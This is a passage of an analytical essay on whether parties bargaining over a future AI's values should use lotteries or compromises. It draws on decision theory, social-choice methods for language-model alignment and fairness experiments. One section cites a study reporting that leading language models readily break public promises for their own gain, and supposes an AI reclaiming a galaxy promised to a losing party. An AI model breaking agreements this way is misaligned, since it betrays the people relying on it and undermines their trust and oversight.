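Some values are about everything that happens, so they don't add up over regions. Forethought raises the possibility of digital minds that people design to serve willingly and never complain, which might be bad even if the minds enjoy it. Suppose P's utility is 1 if no such servants exist anywhere and 0 if any do. Q's utility is proportional to the size of the civilisation that these servants maintain, so Q gets nothing from a future without them.

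| Agreement | P's utility | Q's utility | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|
| No servants anywhere | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Q runs 1 per cent of the universe | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Even division | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Q runs everything | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fair coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Only a lottery gives both parties anything, because every agreement with a certain outcome leaves at least one of them with nothing. P's region is worthless to it as long as Q keeps servants somewhere else. A hybrid good can't help, because Q would want some servants in it. Side payments can't help either, because Q can offer nothing else that P cares about.

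The example depends on P's demand being absolute. If P considers every servant equally bad, its utility falls in proportion to Q's share, and an even division is worth 0.5 to each, the same as the coin. If P thinks the first servants matter most, its utility could follow the quadratic curve, and an even division would be worth only 0.25 to P. Designers would need to know which view P holds to tell whether it needs a lottery. People who say that a practice should exist nowhere may not have considered whether a thousand cases would be any worse than one.

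A demand that something should exist somewhere favors compromise over a lottery. If a party P wants only its religion to survive, one planet might be enough to give P a utility of 1. A lottery would put that outcome at risk, when a compromise could guarantee it and leave almost all the resources to the other parties.

### Projects that need a minimum scale

A party may also get no value from resources until it has enough for its project. Dai's paperclip and staple AIs each need 60 per cent of the universe, so they can't both succeed, and only a lottery gives each a chance. If each needed 40 per cent, an even division would fully satisfy both, and a coin toss would be worth half as much to each.

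With more parties, the best agreement can be a lottery over divisions. Suppose ten parties each need a quarter of the resources to succeed and have no use for more. If they divide everything equally, each gets a tenth, which is too little for any of them. If they draw one winner to take everything, each has a 10 per cent chance of success. If they draw four winners and give each a quarter, everyone's chance rises to 40 per cent.

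Parties can sometimes divide time instead of matter. Suppose two agents of Tomasik's type want different kinds of enormous brain. If each controls all the matter for half the time, and the value of a brain is proportional to how long it lasts, each gets M²/2 for certain, which equals the expected value of the coin toss. *Optimal Random Taxation* (2026) uses the same idea in economics. Even when the best tax policy is a lottery, a government that cares nearly as much about the future as about the present can imitate the lottery with a non-random plan that varies over time.

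Taking turns controlling a universe is harder than taking turns setting a tax. The first party may burn fuel that the second would need, and the second has to trust the first to hand over control. Taking turns also would not help P in the digital servants example, because servants would exist whenever Q was in charge.

### What shape real values have

There is little evidence about how people value shares of the universe, and most of it is argument. Forethought argues that great wealth makes linear values more common. People have self-interested preferences, which each extra unit of money does less to satisfy, and often altruistic ones, for which each extra unit may do as much good as the last. Forethought represents such a person's utility as f(x) + y, where x is spending on self-interested goods, y is spending on altruistic ones, and f has diminishing returns.

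Suppose f(x) is 20√x. The person then does best to spend the first 100 units on self-interested goods and the rest on altruistic ones. The value of a guaranteed half of the resources depends on the total to be divided.

| Total resources | Utility of all | Utility of half | Half as a fraction of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 141 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 600 | 0.55 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 | 500,100 | 0.50 |

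This person strongly prefers a sure half to a coin toss when 100 units are at stake, but is almost indifferent when a million are.

Forethought concludes that very rich people will devote most of their resources to the preferences whose returns diminish most slowly, and that these returns could be linear or even increasing. Such preferences need not be altruistic. Someone might think 2,000 years of bliss is twice as good as 1,000, collect galaxies for their own sake, or want more and more shrines to their own image.

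Others might want more galactic-scale art than a rival has. Two such rivals can't both come out ahead, but they could draw lots for 51 per cent of the resources instead of gambling for everything. Each would have an even chance of winning the contest, and the loser would still have 49 per cent for other purposes.

Forethought treats how billionaires use their money as weak evidence about altruism. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return. They give away around $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income, which suggests that greater wealth won't greatly increase the share that goes to altruistic ends. This is weaker evidence about whether their values are linear, because billionaires reinvest much of the rest and could be saving it for almost any purpose.

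Forethought guesses that about ten times as many people will have approximately linear preferences of some kind as will have altruistic ones. It also expects reflection with the help of superintelligent AI to lead more people to linear views. If that is right, many parties to a bargain over the whole future will be close to the case in the middle row of the first table, and they can do better than a coin toss only if they value different places or find a hybrid good.

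The timing of a bargain may matter for the same reason. Forethought suggests that many people bargaining now could get most of what they want from goods with sharply diminishing returns, whereas once they are rich, their remaining wants will be linear and much harder to satisfy. That seems to favour agreeing early on a sure compromise. Judging by the table, however, the amount at stake in the agreement appears to matter rather than current wealth, and that amount is already vast if the agreement covers every reachable galaxy. A person of modest means who would use distant galaxies altruistically is on the table's bottom row today, so bargaining early helps only with people who don't yet care what happens to those galaxies.

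There may be many such people. Forethought mentions someone who thinks the future is about as good as it can get if their friends and family live good lives and nothing terrible happens elsewhere. A tiny guaranteed share would give this person nearly everything they want, and a lottery would risk it for almost no gain. Forethought also thinks it likely that most people today have no consistent numerical scale for the value of outcomes. For them, v(s) has no definite shape yet, and their choice between half the universe and an even chance of all of it might depend on how designers phrased the question.

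## One draw or many, and whether the result will stand

P and Q could divide the reachable universe into regions of equal value and toss a separate coin for each, instead of settling the whole future with one toss. Each party would still get half on average. But a single toss leaves one party with nothing, while 10,000 tosses would almost certainly leave each with close to half.

Let p be P's chance of winning each region. A region adds 1 to P's count with chance p and 0 otherwise, which has a variance of p(1 − p). The variances of independent tosses add up, so P's count over N regions has a variance of Np(1 − p). P's share is the count divided by N, and its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is

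√(p(1 − p)/N).

If the parties flip a fair coin for each of 10,000 regions, the standard deviation of P's share is half a percentage point. The lottery therefore produces a divided future, in which P's share falls between 49 and 51 per cent about 95 per cent of the time.

The table gives the average utility of these lotteries to a party with diminishing returns (the square-root curve) and to one with increasing returns (the quadratic curve). The last column gives the chance of winning at least 60 per cent of the regions.

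| Separate tosses | Spread of P's share | Square root | Quadratic | At least 60 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 points | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 4 | 25 points | 0.67 | 0.31 | 31% |
| 100 | 5 points | 0.71 | 0.25 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 0.71 | 0.25 | practically none |

If value is linear, the average is 0.5 in every row and the Nash product never changes. Fleurbaey's criterion with the square-root measure rises from 0.25 for one toss to 0.45 for four, and for 100 it almost reaches 0.5, the score for a sure split. Someone who objects to a single toss because it leaves the loser with nothing therefore has little reason to object to 10,000 tosses. But with that many tosses, Dai's paperclip and staple AIs, which each need 60 per cent of the universe, would lose almost all chance of success. A party that wants a lottery because its project needs a huge scale therefore wants a single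 draw.

The spread shrinks this fast only if the regions are about equally valuable and the tosses are independent. If one region holds half the value, the spread never falls below 25 points. If the winner of the first few regions can use them to seize the rest, the later tosses don't affect the outcome. Small parties also need many more draws than large ones. A party with a one in 10,000 chance in each of 10,000 regions wins one on average, but has a 37 per cent chance of winning none. The parties can avoid this by shuffling a deck with one card per region and each party named on its share of the cards. The shuffle then determines which regions each party gets, but the number it gets is fixed.

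A version of this argument has been made about donors who would allocate their whole budget by lottery. If 10,000 donors with equal budgets each hold a separate lottery that gives poverty relief a 60 per cent chance of their whole budget, poverty relief will receive between 59 and 61 per cent of the total about 95 per cent of the time. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt reply that the question of what a single donor should do comes first. Their reply applies especially well to an AI that will shape the whole future, because a single draw would settle its values and there would be no others to average it out.

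### Separate tosses and a joint bargain

Many tosses can also be wasteful. Jenny, for example, is equally confident in two moral theories and has two choices to make. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt assign these values to her four options.

| Option | Total utilitarianism | Common-sense morality |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
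| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If she tosses a separate coin for each question, every row has a 25 per cent chance, including the one where she kills one person and helps the homeless, which is almost the worst option on both theories. If she uses a single toss to choose between the theories, she rules out that row, but also the second row, which scores well on both. Either way, the average score on each theory is 0.

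A joint bargain selects the second row. With the disagreement point at −10 for both theories, the row's Nash product is 19 × 19 = 361, compared with 10 × 10 = 100 for the tosses. If Jenny's confidence in one theory is p and she weights the coins to match, the tosses are worth 20p − 10 to that theory. This exceeds the 9 it gets from the second row only if p is above 0.95, so the second row is better for both theories when p is between 0.05 and 0.95.

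Jenny wouldn't have this problem if she maximised a weighted sum. Killing the one person is better by 1 according to total utilitarianism but worse by 19 according to common-sense morality, so with equal weights she would let the two die. By the same arithmetic, she would spend the money on extinction risk. She would choose the second row whether she took the questions separately or together.

Tossing a separate coin for each region is wasteful in the same way when the parties value different regions, so parties who must do this should at least be free to swap regions afterwards.

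### Randomised and shared answers in current AI systems

Developers of language models face a small version of the choice between a lottery and a compromise whenever raters disagree about a model's answers. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers, developers fit one score to each answer, and the model learns to produce answers with high scores. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that under idealised conditions these scores rank answers by how often people prefer them to a randomly chosen alternative. This is a voting rule called the Borda count. It favours an answer that nobody strongly opposes over one that some people love and others hate, so critics complain that it rewards blandness.

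Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, propose a method that can randomise. A maximal lottery is a set of odds over the answers that no other set of odds beats by majority preference. One set beats another if, when we draw an answer from each, more people on average prefer the first answer to the second than the reverse.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on 2,048 artificial comparisons of three colours. In one population, two in five people ranked red first, then green, then blue, and the rest ranked blue first, then red, then green. The model trained with RLHF almost always answered red, which is everyone's first or second choice. The model trained towards a maximal lottery almost always answered blue, the favourite of the majority and the last choice of everyone else. This second model randomised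 only when the preferences formed a cycle, with most people preferring red to blue, blue to green, and green to red. It then gave each colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF model answered green.

A maximal lottery between P and Q therefore picks the majority's choice rather than drawing in proportion to support. If 51 per cent of people support P and 49 per cent support Q, P wins with certainty. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, find a related weakness. When evaluators use these lotteries to choose between models, the lotteries can favour models that serve some groups of users very badly. In a perfect three-way cycle, however, the equal odds are hard to fault. As *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) points out, any definite choice would arbitrarily favour one of three equally large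 groups.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, want the odds to match the population instead, which can be done exactly by picking a person at random and giving that person's favourite answer. They prove that no rule can both guarantee every group odds in some proportion to its size and always select an answer that beats every other by majority vote. With a 51 to 49 split, the second requirement gives the smaller group's favourite answer no chance of being selected.

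Pooled comparisons also don't contain enough information for exact proportionality. Suppose half the raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair of answers then divides the raters equally. The same is true if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Yet everyone's second choice is B in the first population and A in the second. A developer who sees only the totals can't tell which answers belong in the lottery or which would be the natural compromise. Halpern and colleagues report that asking each rater for two comparisons instead of one can distinguish such populations, under some assumptions about how people's preferences are structured.

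Kim and colleagues approximate proportional odds by finding, for each answer, the rival that does best against it. The share of people who still prefer the answer to that rival is the largest share that could rank it first, and the method sets the odds in proportion to these shares. They tested it on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Under RLHF and a maximal lottery, some films that people ranked first had no chance of selection. Under the new method, even the worst-treated film had on average about 49 per cent of its proportional chance. Greater proportionality made the recommendations less popular, with people preferring them to a random film 60 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for RLHF. Results were much weaker when they trained a language model on questions about ten colours, where the worst-treated colour had only 9 per cent of its proportional chance.

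Researchers call the aim of matching the spread of a population's answers distributional pluralism. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that expresses an opinion 70 per cent of the time if 70 per cent of people hold it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, contrast this with Overton pluralism, which presents the range of views that people support. Suppose 50 per cent of a city want many more car-free streets, 30 per cent want them with exemptions, and 20 per cent want no change. A distributional model would give one of these answers in each reply, with probabilities that match those percentages, while an Overton model would give all three in the same reply. Wu and Bodhwani surveyed 70 works and found 29 that specified both an aim and a human population to measure it against. Among those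 29, distributional pluralism appeared 18 times and Overton pluralism four times.

They also warn that a model can match overall support for an option while misrepresenting each group. If 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of an equally large group favour an option, a model that reverses the two figures still gets the overall 50 per cent right.

Popular assistants randomise very little in practice. In *The One-Word Census* (2026), 105 models from more than twenty laboratories each had to choose one answer from many equally good ones. On one question, "oak" made up 95 per cent of all answers. Heavily trained assistants from the major laboratories conformed most.

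*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) develops both a lottery and a shared answer for groups that want a statement of their views. The lottery over statements has the highest Nash product. It is also stable, in the sense that no subgroup could do better with a share of the probability equal to its share of the people. An imposed majority choice fails this test. If 60 people in 100 imposed their favourite statement, the other 40 would get nothing, whereas a 40 per cent chance of their own favourite would give them something.

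When a group needs a single statement, Blair and Larson search for the one that best suits its least satisfied member. A language model prompted with each person's opinion estimates how natural the statement would sound coming from that person. The paper reports perplexity, a measure of how surprising the text is to the model, so lower is better. Across three disputes, their best search method scored 2.87 for the least satisfied member, compared with 6.35 for the best of four ordinary drafts and 15.69 for the Habermas Machine, an earlier system that drafts group statements and refines them through criticism and voting. A different model wrote the Habermas Machine's statements, which may explain part of the gap. The test is indirect, and in a separate check the model's estimates correlated only weakly with people's own ratings. Blair and Larson advise groups to use the statements as material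 for discussion rather than as binding decisions.

Randomising is easier to defend for a chatbot's answers than for a bargain over the future. A chatbot answers millions of times, so each view gets close to its intended share, as it would if each of 10,000 regions held its own draw. Halpern and colleagues recommend sampling from a mixture of models because this preserves diversity over repeated use. An AI that fixes the course of the future would draw only once, so repetition couldn't bring each view close to its share.

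An AI that acts over a long period must also remember what it has drawn. Suppose Blair and Larson's lottery gives equal odds to "Ban it now" and "Allow it always". The model writes one word at a time, so it picks the first word at random. Once it has written "Ban", it can only continue with "it now". Blair and Larson calculate the odds for each word given the words before it, and prove that the finished statements appear with exactly the same odds as in the original lottery. If the model drew afresh at every word, it might write "Ban it always", which nobody chose. An AI that redrew its values every day could do worse, for example by building a city one day and demolishing it the next.

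### Machina's mother

*Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina 1989) gives a well-known example of why it can be hard to keep to a draw. A mother has one indivisible treat and two children who both want it. She doesn't mind which child gets it but prefers a coin toss to simply choosing one. She tosses the coin and the daughter wins. The son then points out that his mother prefers a toss to giving the treat to his sister, so she should toss again. If she agrees and he wins, his sister can make the same argument. The mother must refuse at some point, or she will never give the treat to either child.

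Repeated tosses could be ruinous for P and Q. Suppose each toss delays the settlement of space, which loses 1 per cent of the resources still reachable. A machine that recalculated the Nash product after each toss would keep tossing, and after 69 tosses half the resources would be gone.

Machina answers that the mother has no reason to ignore the first toss. Her son has already had his chance, so giving the treat to his sister now is different from giving it to her without a toss. The son's argument assumes that only future possibilities should affect the mother's choice. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) quotes Machina's reply that this assumption, known as consequentialism, is "essentially a dynamic version of" Independence, the principle that people like the mother already reject. Someone who rejects Independence before a toss can also reject it afterwards.

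*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) defends such people in a similar way. Critics say that these people's preferences leave them badly off by their own standards when they make several choices in a row. But if the mother values a fair chance for its own sake, a critic who counts only treats isn't judging her by her own standards.

DiGiovanni defends the opposite view, drawing on the philosopher Brian Hedden's idea of "time-slice rationality". According to this idea, a person at different times isn't a single decision-maker, so rationality doesn't require anyone to keep to an earlier plan. The mother may still have a moral reason to keep a promise to her daughter. But if she now thinks another toss would be best, her earlier intention to stop after one doesn't make it irrational to toss again.

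Remembering the result solves the mother's problem only because she keeps control of the treat and doesn't want it herself. If P wins a toss for the future, P will gladly stick to the result, but Q will have a strong reason to look for a way to avoid it.

### Garrabrant's couple

Scott Garrabrant, who proposes that agents should maximise products of utilities instead of sums, gives a harder case in which a couple has to follow a plan that looks worse once they know the outcome. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so they would move to Boston if these were the only options. But Bob has an 80 per cent chance of a job in California, which he would like much more than either city. Alice likes California about as much as Boston. They agree to go to California if Bob gets the job and to Atlanta if he doesn't.

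Some invented utilities show how this can happen.

| Option | Bob | Alice | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Boston | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| California | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 8.2 | 2.2 | 18.0 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 8.8 | 2 | 17.6 |

Boston has a higher product than Atlanta when the couple compare the two cities directly. But Atlanta is the better second choice as part of a plan, because Bob already expects so much from California that he can give Alice her preference in the remaining cases. Adding the same chance of California to both cities therefore reverses their order, which violates Independence.

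Now suppose the job falls through and somebody offers to move the couple to Boston for a penny. If they compare the cities afresh, they will pay to abandon their own plan. Garrabrant replies that they won't want to switch. Bob did very well in the possible worlds where he got the job, so it is fair for him to do worse in this one. Garrabrant adds that even a couple who had never discussed the cities might follow the plan they would have made.

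Several commenters objected. One said that Bob still wants to live in Boston, and that a promise to Alice only changes his options to "Boston with Alice upset" and "Atlanta with Alice content". Another wanted to include the job offer in the description of each outcome, as Broome would include a fair chance, so that the couple could value Atlanta more highly after a failed application without violating any axiom. Others denied that a couple has preferences. They saw the product as a rule for making joint decisions, and thought that calling it a form of rationality was likely to confuse people.

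A more practical objection was that Bob could pay Alice to accept Boston, which might leave both better off. Garrabrant agreed that the couple should maximise the sum of their utilities if they could transfer utility freely at a fixed rate, but had chosen a large decision because adequate compensation might not be possible. P and Q may also be unable to compensate each other adequately if there is no resource they both value.

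The most damaging objection for a bargain over the future came from a commenter who would give more help to whoever had the worse luck. Bob has just lost the job he wanted most, and the plan now sends him to his least favourite city. He is expected to accept this because he would have been happy in California, even though he will never live there. The plan is defensible as a deal between two people who each expected to gain, but an ex post egalitarian would let Bob live in Boston.

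### Who could hold the parties to the result

Alice and Bob can rely on affection and habit to keep their agreement, but parties to a bargain over AI values may be strangers with their own weapons and computers. Even if both sincerely prefer a toss to a poor compromise beforehand, the loser would gain by refusing to hand over its resources afterward.

Both parties can foresee this, which reduces the value of the toss. Suppose the loser breaks the agreement with probability r, and the resulting conflict leaves each party with 0.2. The toss is then worth 0.5 − 0.3r to each. At k = 0.4, the toss is better than the compromise only if r is below one third. A party that doubts the other will keep the agreement may sensibly accept a compromise it would otherwise reject.

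A compromise also needs enforcement, but the risks differ. After a single draw, the danger is greatest before the loser gives up its power, because it can no longer resist once the handover is complete. In a divided future, both parties keep enough power to attack each other, perhaps for millions of years, but both also have something to lose. The same is true of many small draws, since a party that loses one region has won others and would risk them by starting a fight. A single draw for everything gives the loser the least reason to cooperate.

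The parties could instead hand their resources to an AI before the draw and have it carry out the result. The loser would then have nothing left to withhold, and the winner couldn't ignore promises to the loser, such as a ban on certain practices. The parties would need to trust the AI rather than each other.

An AI that maximised the winner's utility after the draw would have no reason to toss again. But if P won and the agreement let Q keep one galaxy, that AI would have a reason to take the galaxy back, unless the designers had made the promise part of its goals. An AI that instead chose a complete plan before the draw and followed it, as Garrabrant's couple do, would accept the result and let Q keep its galaxy.

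An AI may break an agreement that it has announced. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that leading language models easily break public promises when it serves their own interests. The study tested models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in games about shared resources and public goods. It asked each model for every decision five times and used the most common answer. On average, 84 to 98 per cent of a model's five answers agreed, so the decisions were fairly stable. These models are no longer the most capable, and an AI carrying out somebody else's bargain might lack the stake that a player in a game has. Still, P and Q would want evidence that the AI would honour their agreement when nobody could force it to.

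An AI that kept to the draw perfectly could create the opposite problem. After a thousand years, P's descendants might share Q's values, and the AI would go on building a future that nobody wanted. The parties could guard against this by allowing changes that both sides, or their successors, accept. Q alone couldn't demand another toss, because P would refuse, but the two could replace the result with something both preferred.

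## What people choose between a coin flip and a split

In Nash's theory, P and Q have no reason to prefer a sure compromise to a coin toss if each of them values the two equally. Economists have tested whether people see a difference between equal chances and equal results, mostly in experiments with students and small sums of money.

In *Fair Procedures*, Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels (2005) used games in which one player makes a proposal and the other accepts or rejects it. In one game, the two players prefer different outcomes, like a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about where. Bolton and colleagues added either an even-handed outcome or an even-handed lottery to the possible proposals, and found similar patterns of acceptance and rejection with each. In another game, a random draw determined the offer, and players accepted a lopsided offer more readily if the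 draw was fair than if it was biased.

A fair lottery can therefore make an unequal result acceptable, which is encouraging for parties like Annie and Bob who have no good compromise. But people may accept two options equally often and still prefer one of them.

### Sharing chances and sharing money

In the dictator game, a standard experiment, one player divides money with a recipient who has no say. Krawczyk and Le Lec (2010), in *‘Give me a chance!’ An experiment in social decision under risk*, compared dividing money with dividing chances to win it. They recruited 128 people in Amsterdam, mostly undergraduates, who earned about €22 each on average. Each dictator had ten tokens to divide. Depending on the round, a token was worth either €2 for certain or a 10 per cent chance of winning €20. When tokens were chances, the players either had separate draws, so that both or neither could win,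 or shared a single draw with one winner.

Someone who compares only the players' average winnings would give the same number of tokens in each case. Someone who cares only about the result would give nothing when there is a single winner. One player will get €20 and the other nothing regardless, so a dictator who would rather win has no reason to give away any chance of it.

About half the dictators behaved selfishly throughout. The table shows the average number of tokens given by the 35 who shared something when tokens were worth money.

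| Meaning of a token | Average tokens given |
|---|---|
| €2 for certain | 2.43 |
| 10 per cent chance of €20, separate draws | 1.98 |
| 10 per cent chance of €20, one winner | 1.34 |

These dictators gave away a little over half as many tokens when only one person could win as when they were sharing money. Krawczyk and Le Lec selected them for their generosity with money, which may exaggerate the gap, but the differences were also statistically significant among all the dictators.

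Neither simple theory explains these choices. Of the 35 participants, about a third clearly treated the two kinds of lottery alike, as someone who cares about chances would, and 15 per cent clearly cared only about results. A quarter fitted both descriptions and 28 per cent fitted neither. Krawczyk and Le Lec conclude that people care about both chances and results, though they acknowledge that some participants may have given away a token or two just to make a good impression.

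Brock, Lange and Ozbay (2012), in *Dictating the Risk*, ran a similar experiment with 152 students at the University of Maryland, half of them dictators. Each dictator had 100 tokens, each worth either ten cents or a 1 per cent chance of winning $10. The dictators gave away 21 tokens on average when sharing money and 18 when sharing chances in a draw with one winner. In that draw, 43 per cent gave the recipient some chance. An even chance was given by 16 per cent, while 22 per cent split the money equally. None of these differences was statistically significant. Dictators who gave more money also tended to give the recipient a better chance.

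Giving dropped most clearly when dictators kept sure money and could give recipients only a chance of a prize. Brock and colleagues took this as evidence that people care about results as well as chances. In a comment reprinted in Le Lec's *Essais en économie expérimentale et comportementale* (2019), Krawczyk and Le Lec offer two other explanations. Most people dislike risk, so dictators may have thought that a 1 per cent chance of $10 was worth less to the recipient than ten cents. Dictators may also have given less because recipients learned only what they had won and could blame bad luck for a dictator's selfishness. Brock and colleagues responded to the comment in 2016. Krawczyk and Le Lec's second explanation is less likely in Amsterdam, where recipients learned what the dictator had decided in the round that counted.

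In both experiments, many people gave a stranger some chance at a prize that only one of the two could win, even though they had nothing to gain by doing so. This is hard to explain if people care only about results. The experiments had conflicting results on whether sharing a chance is as good as sharing money.

### When the split is unequal

Dictators who share a chance also reduce their own chance of winning, so selfishness affects all these numbers. *Sharing or gambling?* (Grimm, Kocher and colleagues, 2020) studies a choice closer to P and Q's, between accepting a split and gambling for the whole amount. In one of its examples, an executive can accept a proposed split of funds between two managers' projects, or argue that the company should back only one and risk losing out.

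They compared these choices with otherwise identical ones involving nobody else. People took more risks when the split would leave them with less than the other person, but their willingness to gamble changed little or not at all when it would leave them with more. Brock and colleagues describe a similar result from an earlier experiment by Bolton and Ockenfels, in which people preferred a risky option to one that was certain to be unfair.

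Certainty alone therefore doesn't make people prefer a split. If Q dislikes getting the smaller part of a compromise, the compromise has lower utility for Q than Q's share of the resources suggests, and Q may prefer to toss a coin.

### Sharing after the luck is known

Even people who accept a gamble may think that the winner should share. Cappelen, Konow and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Just Luck* with students at a Norwegian business school. According to their 2010 working paper, 78 of the 119 participants made four choices between an even chance of 800 kroner or nothing and a sure amount, which ranged from 25 to 400 kroner. The experimenters then paired them up, pooled each pair's earnings and asked them how to divide the total. The other 41 were spectators, who were paid a fixed 350 kroner and divided other people's earnings.

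Spectators split the money equally more than 40 per cent of the time when both members of a pair had gambled and only one had won, but only about 20 per cent of the time when one had gambled and the other had taken the sure amount. Many seem to have thought that people should live with the results of different choices, but that two people who took the same risk should share the winnings.

The working paper estimates that about 40 per cent of participants thought the winner should keep everything, because everyone had started with the same opportunities. About 30 per cent thought that all earnings should be equal. The rest wanted equality only between people who had made the same choice. By this estimate, about 60 per cent would want P to share with Q if P won a toss that both had chosen.

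It made no difference whether the gamble was easy to avoid. Spectators gave losers about 30 per cent of the pooled money on average, even when the only alternative to gambling had been a sure 25 kroner. One might have expected more sympathy for losers who had hardly any alternative.

However, the participants had not agreed beforehand that winners would keep their winnings, whereas P and Q would. Some of the 60 per cent might hold P and Q to that agreement.

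### People who change their minds after a draw

*When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2020) asked people to decide both before and after part of a draw. The 702 participants in San Diego were each paid $15 and distributed lottery tickets between pairs of poor families in Kenya. Each draw had 20 tickets. A computer gave out ten and the participant gave out the other ten. The family with the winning ticket received a $10 donation. The participants had no money of their own at stake and no reason to favour either family.

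Suppose the computer gives eight tickets to family A and two to family B. A participant who wants equal chances gives two to A and eight to B, so that each family has ten. The participant then learns that one of their own tickets has won, though not which one, and is unexpectedly allowed to redistribute them. With the original allocation, A now has only a 20 per cent chance. Giving five tickets to each family makes their chances equal again.

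But a participant who always switches in this way gives A an advantage in the procedure as a whole. A has a 40 per cent chance of winning with one of the computer's tickets and a 25 per cent chance of winning with one of the participant's, or 65 per cent in total.

In 44 per cent of cases, participants first equalised the families' overall chances, then switched to five tickets each. They equalised the overall chances and kept that allocation in only 17 per cent of cases.

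In one round, the computer gave all ten of its tickets to one family. A participant who had given all their own tickets to the other family, and then heard that one of those tickets had won, would know that the other family had won the donation. Switching to five tickets for each family would replace that certain win with a second draw, which is what the mother in Machina's example refuses to do. In the group for which Andreoni and colleagues report separate figures, participants changed their allocation in 68 per cent of cases in this round, about as often as in the other rounds.

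Most participants weren't choosing at random between options they considered equally good. In another version, participants could raise the donation from $10 to $15 by giving all their tickets to the family they had given fewer to. They refused 47 per cent of the time.

The participants may have wanted equal overall chances and then failed to stick to their plan, or they may have followed a simple rule of treating the families equally at each decision. To find out which, Andreoni and colleagues let 72 participants give up the opportunity to revise. Those who had switched to equal shares both times in earlier rounds gave up this opportunity only 17 per cent of the time. Another 46 participants had to say in advance what they would do if one of their tickets won. In 57 per cent of cases they planned to divide their tickets equally, even though this would make the families' overall chances unequal.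 Only 16 per cent of the plans kept the overall chances equal.

These results favour the second explanation. Participants who switched generally said they were equalising the families' chances both times, and none mentioned any conflict between the two decisions. Some gave "Same as before" as their reason for revising. Andreoni and colleagues found a similar pattern when participants divided the prize money instead of the tickets, so confusion about lottery tickets doesn't fully explain the switch.

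They warn that a society of such people might adopt policies to give everyone an equal opportunity, then undermine them once it was clear who had won and lost. Disaster relief is one of their examples. After a flood, helping the victims may seem only fair, but people who expect help have less reason to buy insurance. A public that supported a lottery over AI values might likewise demand another draw, or a share for the loser, when it saw the result.

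### From small sums to AI values

These experiments have important limits as evidence about a bargain over the future. A sure €10 has the same average payoff as an even chance of €20, but people who dislike risk will usually prefer the sure €10. A preference for splitting money therefore doesn't show that people see a moral difference between a coin toss and a compromise at k = 0.5. To test that, experimenters would first have to find a sure amount that each person considered as good as the toss, and then ask which was fairer.

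Money also makes it easy to see what an equal division is, whereas P's and Q's utilities have no common unit.

The participants were also dividing things between people rather than moral theories. In San Diego, they looked at photographs of the families who might receive the money. They might not have felt the same concern for a moral theory, and someone who thinks every family should have a chance needn't think total utilitarianism should have one. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt guess that donors who split their budgets to satisfy two moral theories they find plausible would be less happy to draw lots. The Amsterdam results are consistent with that guess, but the dictators there were sharing a prize with a stranger.

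The stakes might matter too, though it is hard to say in which direction. People might abide by a coin toss for $10 because losing hardly affects them, but object to losing the whole future. Or they might be more willing to redistribute $10 than to reopen an agreement that had prevented a war. Most participants were students in rich countries, and the San Diego sample included few strong conservatives.

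Even a perfect survey of people's preferences wouldn't settle what is fair. Harsanyi could regard the wish to share chances as a mistake, and an ex post egalitarian could say the same about letting winners keep everything. The San Diego results make it especially hard to appeal to majority opinion. Most participants chose equal overall chances when they decided before the draw, but their later revisions would give one family a 65 per cent chance. Nobody showed them that figure, which might have changed their minds.

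### What a hypothetical agreement could take from this

People's reactions are more relevant if an AI's values are supposed to follow from what people would agree to, as Levine and colleagues propose. Designers who predicted that everyone would accept a lottery would be wrong if many people rejected it, even if those people had no good argument against it.

The designers would also have to decide when the imagined agreement takes place, because people who accept equal chances before a draw may want another draw once they know the result.

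Yudkowsky's proposal to ask what people would want if they knew more might resolve this conflict, but the experiments don't show how. Some San Diego participants had made decisions before and after learning whose ticket had won. They still revised their later allocations in 53 to 70 per cent of cases, so experience alone didn't make them consistent. Andreoni and colleagues leave open whether people switch because they haven't worked out the consequences or because they understand them and still think switching is right. Better information might change the minds of the first group but not the second.

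The Norwegian estimates suggest that people also disagree about what fairness requires. An equal compromise can satisfy both people who care about equal chances and people who care about equal results, but at k = 0.4 it is worth less to each party than the coin flip.

An experiment could test how much people would give up for an equal result in such a case. Experimenters could first check that each person, choosing alone, prefers an even chance of €20 to a sure €8. Pairs could then choose between a sure €8 each and a fair coin toss for €20. Spectators could make the same choice for other pairs and, after the toss, say whether the winner should share. Their answers would show whether people who approve of a lottery because both parties prefer it still approve when they see who has lost.
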